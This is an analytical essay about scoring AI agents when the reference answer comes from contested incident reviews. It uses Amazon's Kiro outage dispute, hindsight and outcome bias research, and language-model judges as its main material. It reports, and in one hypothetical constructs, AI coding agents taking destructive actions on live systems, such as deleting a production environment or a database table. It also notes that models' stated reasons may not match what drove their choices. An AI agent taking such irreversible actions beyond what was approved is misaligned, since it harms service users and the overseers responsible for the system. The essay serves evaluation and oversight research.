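# Scoring AI agents when the correct answer is a contested human judgment

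## How an incident review becomes an agent's score

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own through actions such as reading logs, running commands, editing files and changing settings. Companies use agents to change their software systems and to find out why those systems fail, and they have to decide how much an agent may do before a person approves it. To decide, they use trust metrics, such as the share of the agent's diagnoses that were right or the share of its actions that did damage. Calculating a trust metric requires an answer to compare the agent with, and that answer often comes from an incident review, the investigation after a failure in which people try to establish what happened and why. Software teams call the report of such a review a postmortem. Reviewers can disagree, however, or be wrong.

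### The Kiro dispute

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost one service, Cost Explorer, in one region of mainland China. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and had followed a change that engineers left to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to these people, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports both this account and Amazon's response that it was "user error, not AI error". Amazon said that Kiro requests authorization by default but the engineer had wider permissions than expected, and that the involvement of an AI tool was a "coincidence".

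Amazon said in a public statement that a misconfigured role caused the interruption. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company added that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action.

The two accounts hardly contradict each other, and both may well be true. The newspaper's sources described what Kiro did. Amazon described why Kiro was able to do it, and did not address the deletion in its statement. They disagree about which of the two facts to call the cause. Amazon's remark about other tools only partly supports its side. It shows that the permissions made such an accident possible, but it does not show that an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted a live environment, which someone deciding how far to trust Kiro would want to know.

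The fault may also lie with whoever set the rules for approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports, citing the Financial Times, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. AWS made peer review mandatory for production access only afterwards. The Decoder finds the late safeguards hard to reconcile with a finding of simple user error. That seems fair, but a missing approval step is not Kiro's fault either. Whether a review names the person who set the rules, the engineer or the agent depends on how its investigators settle on one cause.

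The event counts as one fault for Kiro under the finding of the newspaper's sources and none under Amazon's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), classifies the event as an AI Incident and gives the AI system's "malfunction" as the direct cause of the harm. The entry's text is marked as AI-generated and comes with a warning not to report it as the OECD's official view, so it adds little evidence about what happened in December. But a data set of agent failures drawn from the OECD's monitor would include a fault that one drawn from Amazon's findings would lack.

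The number of events is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported a second outage that involved Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told the technology news site GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. AI tools caused two outages at AWS, one, or none, depending on whose finding one adopts. The Decoder also reports that Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The reliability of that claim depends on how reviewers assign fault. If they record each accident with an AI tool as user error, the count of AI mistakes will stay low whatever the tools do.

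An incident's stated cause can also change before it reaches the record. In March 2026 Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, held a meeting that covered a series of outages on its shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document for the meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits CNBC with reporting the deletion and says that both outlets viewed the documents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

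None of these accounts explains why the line was deleted, and it may have been wrong. Still, a person who scored Amazon's tools from the final document would not have known that the tools were blamed in an earlier draft. In the wiki case, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" but granted that the AI tool's advice was inaccurate. On this reading, the tool gave a wrong answer but was not at fault, so a scorer would have to record accuracy and fault separately.

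Officials and engineers split in much the same way over the cause of the November 2026 outages, which hit Microsoft's email, US flights and several banks within five days. In *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suspects AI itself. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Senator Mark Warner's office links the bank failures to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) quotes the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, who saw ordinary cascading failures.

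### The agent as investigator and the agent as actor

An incident review can involve an agent as an investigator or as an actor. As an investigator, the agent diagnoses a failure, and someone compares its diagnosis with the reviewers' own. As an actor, it did something before or during the failure, and the reviewers judge its conduct. Kiro was in this second role in December 2025.

It has since worked as an investigator too. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes how the team that runs Kiro's own servers uses it to examine alarms. In the main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling midway. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the ticket contained a diagnosis, supporting evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call made the decision. The agent has read-only access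 to the AWS accounts it examines, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Somarouthu calls the diagnosis "defensible", a weaker claim than "correct". The agent attributed the stalled responses to either a production bug or capacity scaling. If a later review named just one of these causes, a grader would have to decide whether the agent had been right, half right or merely vague.

AWS also sells an investigator, the AWS DevOps Agent, in which a lead agent plans the inquiry and assigns tasks to specialized sub-agents. AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product* explains how its developers grade it. They build a test application and break it on purpose, for instance by deploying a change that removes the permission to write to a storage service. An alarm goes off and the agent investigates. A second language model then compares the agent's report with the known cause and scores it 1 if the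 two match in substance and 0 if they don't. To pass, the agent must identify the faulty deployment by reasoning correctly from the right evidence.

In such a test the developers know the cause because they planted it, but they don't have that knowledge for real incidents. For those, a member of the AWS team regularly samples production runs and marks whether the agent's output was accurate. This is one person's judgment, and the post does not mention a second reader.

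### From the event to a decision

An outage becomes a score in several steps, and information can be lost at each one. First, an environment is lost and a service goes down. This leaves evidence, such as logs, permission settings, the agent's record of its steps and what the engineers remember. The written evidence can be very large for agents. AWS shows one run of the DevOps Agent that took about 25 minutes and left 454 separately logged operations. The developers go through such records by hand, marking steps as pass or fail.

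Then people review the evidence. Amazon calls its process Correction of Error and says teams review incidents together regardless of the impact on customers. The reviewers know the outcome, which can make the danger look more obvious than it was at the time. For example, the senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable" was speaking after they had happened.

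The review ends with a recorded cause, often a single phrase such as "misconfigured role". Up to this point the aim has been to keep the failure from happening again, and the phrase may be enough for that. Amazon, for example, could require peer review without settling whether Kiro had behaved badly.

When someone uses the phrase as the correct answer for scoring an agent, it becomes a reference label, the recorded answer against which the agent's output counts as right or wrong, whether or not that answer is true. This step is easy to miss because it takes so little work. In announcing the general release of the DevOps Agent, AWS advises new customers to pick an incident their team investigated in the past 30 days, have the agent investigate it again and compare the results. AWS says this will demonstrate "accuracy improvements". But if the agent and the team name different causes, the comparison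 alone doesn't show whether the agent improved on the team's finding or made a mistake. A customer who uses the team's finding as the label will mark the agent wrong even when the team was wrong.

Teams use the labels to score the agent, and the scores to decide whether it may only read, may propose changes for a person to approve, or may make changes itself. Sometimes the agent also receives the labels. On the team that Somarouthu describes, each correction by an engineer is added to every later session, and closed tickets are added to an archive that the agent searches first. This probably improves the agent's work. But because the agent has seen its reviewers' earlier judgments, a new diagnosis that matches theirs is weaker evidence than a match from an agent that hadn't seen them.

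### The trust metrics

The examples below use invented figures unless they name a source.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent's diagnosis matches the reference label. An agent that matches the label in 47 of 50 incidents has an accuracy of 94%. AWS gives the same figure for the "root cause accuracy" of its DevOps Agent, as reported by customers and partners who tried it before its general release, but does not explain in the announcement who judged the causes correct, or how. The score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. AWS runs each test scenario several times and tracks both whether the agent passed at least once and what share of its attempts passed. In one scenario the agent passed one of three attempts, which scored 1 on the first measure and 0.33 on the second.

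The fault rate scores the agent as an actor, and is the share of its actions or tasks in which reviewers found it at fault. If an agent made 1,000 changes and reviewers found it at fault in four, its fault rate is 0.4%. If they had attributed one of those four to user error, the rate would be 0.3%, a quarter lower, even though the agent did the same things. A fault rate is close to meaningless without its denominator, because some people divide by incidents instead of actions, and the same four faults in ten incidents would then give a rate of 40%.

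The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that a person rejects or changes. If engineers change 30 of 300 proposed fixes, the rate is 10%. The person judges each proposal when deciding whether to accept it, rather than in a later review, so they usually do not know the outcome yet. A low rate can mean that the agent is good or that tired people approve whatever it proposes. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs. Such a rate could be calculated from these counts, although a correction can also concern a detail in a diagnosis that the engineer otherwise accepted.

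Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent gives 50 diagnoses with 80% confidence and 40 match the labels, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 match, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A calibrated agent's confidence can still be uninformative. An agent that gives every diagnosis 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its good diagnoses from its bad ones.

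The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, takes account of both. For each case, let p be the probability that the agent gave to its diagnosis, and let y be 1 if the diagnosis matches the label and 0 if it does not. Over N cases the score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. An agent that states 90% confidence in its diagnosis scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on that case if the diagnosis matches the label and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. The agent that states 70% on every case, and matches the label in 70% of them, averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An agent that made the same diagnoses but gave 100% to those that match and 0% to the rest would score 0.

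An agent cannot improve its score, on average, by misstating its confidence. If the real chance of a match is q and the agent reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. However, because q is the chance of matching the label, an agent that is sure the true cause is a software bug, and equally sure that the reviewers will write "user error", gets its best Brier score by giving the bug a probability of zero.

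### Agreement between reviewers, and errors in the labels

One way to check a label is to ask a second person. Suppose two reviewers separately go through the same 100 incidents, each involving an agent, and decide whether the agent was at fault.

| | Reviewer B: agent at fault | Reviewer B: agent not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: agent at fault | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewer A: agent not at fault | 10 | 60 | 70 |
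| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents. Some of that would happen by luck, since both say "not at fault" most of the time. Two people who blamed the agent in a random 30% of cases would agree on blame in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of incidents and on innocence in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% together. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the agreement that luck leaves over the reviewers actually achieved:

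kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Correcting for chance matters most when faults are rare. If two reviewers each blame the agent in five incidents out of 100, but never in the same incident, they still agree on the other 90. Chance alone would give agreement on 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero despite the high raw agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and can also handle more than two reviewers and missing verdicts.

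If the newspaper's sources are one reviewer and Amazon is the other, the December outage belongs in one of the cells that hold a 10. When two reviewers give opposite labels, at least one label is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Two reviewers who share a bias can also agree and both be wrong, and kappa cannot detect that bias.

Errors in reference labels go by the name of label noise, and it matters a good deal whether they lean. Say that an agent was truly at fault in 50 of 100 incidents and that the reviewers mislabel ten. If the slips are random, about five go each way, and the recorded count stays near 50. If the noise is one-sided and all ten slips turn an agent's fault into "user error", the count drops to 40, and a larger sample with the same habit would come out just as far off. (The even split is doing some work here. With rare faults even random slips distort the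 rate, since there are many more innocent cases to mislabel than guilty ones.)

There are reasons to expect bias in disputes like the one over Kiro. Amazon both uses the tool in its own operations and sells it, which, as GeekWire points out, makes talk of AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome to the company. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may have been biased the other way. According to Engadget, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. People under that pressure may be quick to blame the tool. Neither motive shows that anyone was wrong about the December outage. But if a company labels all its incidents through the same process, the same bias will affect every label, and adding more incidents will not average it out.

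## What knowing the outcome does to the judge

A reviewer with no stake in an agent's reputation can still misjudge the agent because they know how things turned out. Psychologists distinguish two such errors: hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome look more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias, which makes a decision look worse when it happened to turn out badly. A reviewer judging the engineer who let Kiro change a live environment could make either error. Under hindsight bias, the reviewer overestimates how likely a deletion looked beforehand. Under outcome bias, the reviewer may get that likelihood right and still think less of the engineer than if Kiro had made the change without trouble.

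The two errors can add up. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe two ways an outcome can affect a judge's rating of a decision. First, learning the outcome raises the judge's estimate of how probable it was, and the judge gives a worse rating to a decision that seems to have been high-risk. Second, learning the outcome changes the rating directly, even if the judge knows the odds. An experimenter can prevent the first effect by stating the odds. Incident reviewers usually can't, since nobody knows what chance a given agent had of deleting a given environment, so both effects can influence their ratings.

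Hindsight bias has three components, which Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe as independent of one another. The memory component shifts people's recall of their earlier estimates towards what happened. Inevitability is the impression that the event was bound to happen, and foreseeability is the impression that one saw it coming. An engineer who tells an investigator "I had my doubts about that change" may be showing the memory component, and the AWS employee who called the outages "entirely foreseeable" may have been showing foreseeability. Either could also be telling the truth, and only something they wrote down before the outage would settle it.

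### Judging how foreseeable it was

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event with four possible endings. One account described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. A fifth of the students read only the account. The rest, in four groups, also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true. For three of these groups, that sentence was false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account.

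English-speaking students who read about the Gurka case without an ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%. Those who were told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the events, and in every one, students who were told an ending rated it more likely than students who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In the Gurka case, the probabilities that the four groups gave to the ending they had each been told add up to about 171%. The groups had the same evidence apart from one sentence, so they can't all have been right about what that evidence implied.

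The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this fact 4.28 when they knew no ending, 5.78 when they believed the British had won and 4.11 when they believed the Gurkas had won. This may be the more damaging effect in an incident review, because reviewers choose which few of thousands of log entries go into the report. A warning that looked routine at the time can seem crucial once they know the outcome.

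Fischhoff then told new students the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points. When another class had to guess how other, uninformed students had answered, it gained 8.7. That last task is close to what a reviewer does when asking what the engineer on call should have expected. Fischhoff also describes a study of the memory component. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

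Later researchers have had mixed success repeating the 1975 result. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success came in 2021, when Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, both come from projects that also looked at depressive symptoms, and their titles are so similar that the two may not be independent.

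The older literature points to a real but modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and arrived at a correlation of r = 0.17. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to a difference in standard deviations by

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35

which is a little over half of what Chen and colleagues found. People's familiarity with the task also changed the size of the effect, and trivia questions of the kind found in almanacs produced unusually large ones. So the laboratory average is a poor guide to how far a given on-call engineer will be off. The direction is more dependable than the amount.

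### Judging how good the decision was

Baron and Hershey tested whether people rate a decision lower when it turns out badly, even if they know everything the decision maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

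The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight said they had not taken the outcome into account, although they had.

Students might suspect a surgeon of knowing more than they were told, so Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel in a later experiment. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the gamble, people rated his thinking 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his thinking lower if the gamble would have won (9.3) than if it would have lost (15.1).

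Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision maker ignored a visible risk. People can also learn the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions, so a company that counts how often an agent's deletions do damage is using outcomes properly. But a reviewer who has the full record of what the agent could see makes an error by letting the damage lower the mark for that one decision.

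Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The original students had seen both, which let some of them remember their earlier answer and repeat it. The effect was much larger in the new study. Decisions were rated 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death, and for a physician's decision the gap was 1.10 standard deviations. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most people in this sample thought that outcomes should count. The 44 who thought they should not still rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. A company that has its reviewers sign a statement that they will judge the decision and ignore the damage should expect the damage to influence their ratings to a similar degree.

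Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anesthesiologists 21 cases of complications under anesthesia. Each case had two versions, the real one and a copy that changed only the injury, from mild and reversible to severe and permanent or the reverse. The anesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard in the severe version.

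Knowing the outcome can change whether a judge passes someone. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors of trainee doctors, nearly all general practitioners, graded a trainee's reasoning in six ambiguous cases. In one case, a patient is short of breath, and the trainee assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version of the case and gets worse in the other, because it was a clot. The supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly, and the lowest passing grade in the Netherlands is 6.

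(The harsher mark may well be the fairer one here. The trainee did overlook something in both versions, and the experiment had no group that saw no ending, so it shows that the two marks can't both be right without showing which is wrong.)

The supervisors also wrote comments, and about 97% of their points concerned the steps of the diagnosis rather than the result. When a case ended badly, they criticized those steps more, making 2.35 negative points per case against 1.80. This makes outcome bias hard to spot in a postmortem. A biased review can contain only sensible-looking remarks about checks the agent skipped, some of which a reviewer would have let go if the same run had ended well.

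Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, included the missing group, physicians who were not told the outcome. They sent written cases to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners and randomly assigned each to read a good ending, a bad ending or none. The physicians said whether the care was adequate and how likely a bad outcome had been. The table shows the three cases in which the ending affected their answers.

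| Case, and quality of care as the researchers intended it | Ending | Physicians who called the care adequate | Estimated likelihood of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | Good | 88% | 20.0% |
| | None | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32.4% |
| Trauma, below-average care | Good | 43% | 31.5% |
| | None | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Bad | 9% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain, poor care | Good | 24% | 38.2% |
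| | None | 8% | 49.2% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62.2% |

Both biases appear together, and they work in both directions. A bad ending led most physicians to reject good care that most otherwise accepted. Few physicians approved of poor care to begin with, so a bad ending could not lower approval much. When poor care ended well, three times as many physicians approved of it as in the group that read no ending, although the uncertainty ranges of those two figures overlap slightly. Plaum and colleagues point out that hospitals mostly investigate cases that went badly, and so miss poor care that happened to end well. Reviews of agents have the same gap, since nobody investigates when an agent deletes a directory without looking inside and the directory turns out to be empty.

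### Judgments that resist the outcome

The fourth case that Plaum and colleagues used, a headache treated with excellent care, showed no effect. Physicians who read of a bad outcome estimated its likelihood at 8.0%, compared with 6.6% among those who read no ending. The researchers suggest that the bad outcome was so rare that everyone recognized it as bad luck. Outcome bias may occur only when the decision has some real weakness.

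A more direct challenge comes from surveys from 2002, in which randomly chosen Iowa physicians read about malpractice cases, with quotations from the expert witnesses on each side, and said whether the patient should have seen a specialist. In the three closed cases, between 47% and 88% of the primary care physicians would have decided differently from the defendant. When the researchers altered the cases for other groups of physicians, changing the patient's outcome hardly affected the answers, but changing the symptoms affected them a good deal.

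The wording of the question may be one reason the outcome mattered so little there and so much to the anesthesiologists. The Iowa physicians had to choose between referral and no referral, and did not have to grade a colleague. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, saw a similar split in discussion groups of British doctors. The groups discussed a psychiatric case and learned halfway through that it had ended in suicide, in homicide or without incident. They kept the treatment plans they had favored before, but their reading of the case changed. Doctors who learned of a homicide began to stress passages about danger to others that they had previously passed over. These findings are preliminary and come from ten participants, so they can support this explanation but not establish it.

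Hugh and Dekker argue in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* that the imprecise legal definition of negligence leaves room for both biases. "Was the agent at fault?" is at least as imprecise, so it could leave room for them too. "Would you have run this command with this information?" is more precise. The Iowa result has other possible explanations, though. Every reader saw quotations with arguments for both sides, and a malpractice suit suggests harm whatever the last line says.

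*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect of knowing the outcome depends on the question asked. The 212 participants read about three hospital incidents, along with the findings of an investigation, in which the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. As the harm increased, ratings of how responsible the staff were rose from 2.99 to 3.16 to 3.25 on a five-point scale. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about 4, perhaps because they were already high. Of the 71 healthcare staff, 18 chose a punitive recommendation after a death and 9 after little or no harm. The effects were weaker among patient safety specialists but still present.

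In some situations the bias reverses. Groß and Bayen describe an experiment by Nestler and colleagues in which people who lost money on a risky stock purchase in an invented scenario rated the loss as less foreseeable than people did beforehand. An older study found less hindsight bias in laid-off factory workers than in colleagues who had kept their jobs. A plausible reason is that people can avoid blaming themselves if they believe nobody could have seen the loss coming. But Groß and Bayen call the evidence for such motives inconclusive, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from their pooled studies that the bias comes more from how people think than from what they want to believe.

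If the self-protective reading is right, who writes the review will influence which way it errs. An engineer who approved an agent's permissions would tend to find the accident unforeseeable, while a colleague from another team would tend to find it obvious. Averaging their reviews would cancel out the errors only if they happened to be equally large.

### Warning, rethinking and blinding

The simplest remedy, telling reviewers about the bias, does not work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. *I knew it all along* cites a 1977 experiment in which people were taught about hindsight bias and told to avoid it, but still showed it. This is probably because people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the case, and can no longer return to what they knew before.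 Part of the bias may be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment in which hindsight bias appeared together with better estimates about new cases.

General reflection does not seem to help either. The supervisors in the study by van Sassen and colleagues graded each trainee again after writing out their comments, and the scores did not change.

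More specific exercises have better prospects. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* allows that helping people to reconstruct their past perspective might help. One way is to make reviewers explain how the same situation could have ended differently. This addresses a problem that Fischhoff compared to solving a maze backwards, where someone who starts at the exit never notices the wrong turns open to a person coming in. Aiyer and colleagues also cite work from 2016 in which people showed less outcome bias when they focused on the decision maker's intentions before giving a rating. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be to read its instructions and plan before reading about the damage. However, language models sometimes write reasons that don't match what drove their choice, so the plan is weaker evidence of intent than it looks.

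Hiding the outcome is the only remedy that removes the cause, because an outcome that reviewers don't know and can't guess can't influence their verdict. In the study by Plaum and colleagues, 84% of the physicians who read no outcome accepted the good care, 31% accepted the below-average care and 8% accepted the poor care. When physicians read a bad outcome, the order stayed the same, but fewer than 50% accepted the good care, so a panel that decides by majority would have rejected it.

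Hiding the outcome from reviewers works well when an agent took an action. A company can show them what the agent knew up to the moment it acted and ask whether the action was reasonable. It has to mix in decisions from runs that ended well, or the reviewers will soon work out that every case went wrong. The reviewers also can't be the people who investigated the failure or the engineer who was on call that night, because they already know the outcome. Investigators have to know it, since they work back from the damage.

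Graders can't be fully blinded when they score an agent that diagnoses failures, because they need the true cause to check its diagnosis. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes the same problem in medicine, where a diagnosis is found to be wrong only later, when more is known about the patient, so whoever decides that there was an error knows the right answer. The verdict can still be split between two reviewers. One who doesn't know the cause could judge whether the diagnosis followed from the evidence available at 2:33 in the morning, and the other could then check whether it was correct.

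### Language models as judges

AWS already uses a language model to grade its DevOps Agent, and models are far cheaper than panels of engineers. But models are trained on human writing, so they could have picked up human biases. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two studies that suggest they have. In 2024, Almeida and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility, this time on models, and found much larger effects than in people. In 2026, Matsuura and colleagues found that models' clinical judgments shifted when the models were given a patient's complete timeline, including later events. The legal study is closer to judging fault, but the 2024 models were far less capable than today's.

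Nakayashiki's own experiment tested whether a chance failure would make a model abandon a good decision. It therefore looked for outcome bias in how models act, not in how they grade others. It used 11 models that were available in October 2026. In each of 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, an agent can use either of two tools. In a log of at least 180 runs of each tool, the better one succeeds 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, the agent picks the better tool, which happens to fail. That failure should not change which tool the agent picks, because one more failure lowers the success rate of a tool with 255 successes in 300 runs only from 85.0% to 84.7%.

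A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the standard instruction of ReasoningBank, a method that lets agents store what they learn from past runs. A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and had to name the tool it would use first. With the lesson from the failure, it named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. With an irrelevant note instead, it did so in 0.4%, even though it had read about the same failure.

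To separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the bare news, Nakayashiki compared four conditions. If Y is the share of sessions that name the worse tool, the effect is

[Y(failure, lesson) − Y(success, lesson)] − [Y(failure, irrelevant note) − Y(success, irrelevant note)] = 0.112

with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126. The bare news did almost no harm. The trouble came from having a model explain a failure and then handing the explanation to another session as advice. That is uncomfortably close to what a postmortem does. The agent that triages alarms for Kiro's own servers, for instance, starts each session with the corrections that engineers have made to its earlier work, and any hindsight in those corrections would come along.

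Some of the 0.112 may be reasonable caution. The effect was only 0.042 in the half of the tasks where the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 0.181 in the other half, where a recent failure could be reasonable evidence that the tool was still broken. Baron and Hershey describe this use of outcomes as legitimate, so only the 0.042 is clearly an error.

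When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the corresponding effect was almost zero (0.002). Results also varied widely between models. In an exploratory breakdown, the effect of bad luck carried over in six models, reaching as much as 0.352. The five models that stayed below 0.10 were all made by Anthropic or OpenAI. Because each model read only its own lessons, the experiment can't show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or followed them too readily. Anyone choosing a model as a judge will probably find the spread between models more useful than the average.

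Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added three sentences to the writing instruction, telling the model to consider whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if it was not. This cut the choice of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%, so a warning does seem to help models more than people. The second remedy changed how ReasoningBank handles outcomes. It normally uses one instruction after a success and another, which asks for recovery procedures, after a failure. Nakayashiki replaced both with a single neutral instruction and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, which cut the rate to 3.1%. Either of these two changes may explain the improvement. Neither remedy met the study's preset standard for every model. A review template that opens with "What should the agent have done differently?" has the same fault as the original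 instruction, because it does not allow the answer "nothing".

The outcome is easier to hide from a model than from a person. A fresh session has only the text it is given and what the model learned in training, so a company can cut the log off just before the agent acted, ask for a verdict, and repeat this with a thousand other runs. The exception is an incident that made the news. If the training data included reports of the December outage, the model may recognize the case from the log, and no one can remove that information just for the review.

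## How an investigation settles on one cause

Even a reviewer without hindsight bias would have to choose a cause, because most failures have several and the record often has room for only one.

### The counterfactual test

The usual way to decide whether a factor caused a failure is to ask whether the failure would have happened without it. If not, the factor is a "but-for" cause. This test is sound but limited, because it rarely singles out one factor, as a hypothetical outage at an online shop illustrates.

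Months before the outage, someone gives the shop's coding agent an account that can delete tables in the live database. One afternoon an engineer asks the agent to remove leftover test tables. The agent lists every table whose name begins with "test", including a price table the checkout still uses, and writes a script to delete them all. The shop requires a second person to review people's changes to the live database, but nobody has extended the rule to agents. The agent runs the script at 14:05, and the checkout stops working. The shop keeps a copy of the database that runs 30 minutes behind, for accidents like this one, but no alert fires until 14:45, ten minutes after the copy has deleted the table too. The engineers have to rebuild the table from an old backup, and the checkout is down for six hours.

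| Factor | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| Faulty change | The script deletes only test tables, and the checkout keeps working |
| Broad permissions | The deletion fails, and the checkout keeps working |
| Missing review | A reviewer probably notices the price table, and the script never runs |
| Slow alert | Engineers switch to the delayed copy before 14:35, and the outage is short |

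All four factors pass the test, though not equally well. The argument that the missing review passes depends on a guess about what a reviewer would have noticed. The slow alert passes only if the event to explain is the six-hour outage. It fails if the event is the deletion, which happened before the alert. So investigators influence the finding as soon as they decide how to describe what went wrong.

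Each factor was necessary for this outage, but none was sufficient. The four factors can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and in this example only the combination with all four produces six hours of downtime. Nobody can divide the blame by how much of the outage each factor accounts for. Removing any one of them prevents the whole outage, so each factor's share would be 100% and the four shares would add up to 400%.

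The list of causes doesn't end at four. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that every accident has an infinite set of but-for causes. For example, an injured worker would have been unharmed if they had stayed at home that day. At the shop, the but-for causes also include the engineer's wish to tidy up and someone's choice to give a live table a name beginning with "test". In *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of a handbook on incident reporting, investigators therefore use counterfactual reasoning only to separate causal factors from background. They then apply other techniques to find the root causes, which the chapter defines as those that threaten future safety.

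### Where the investigator stops

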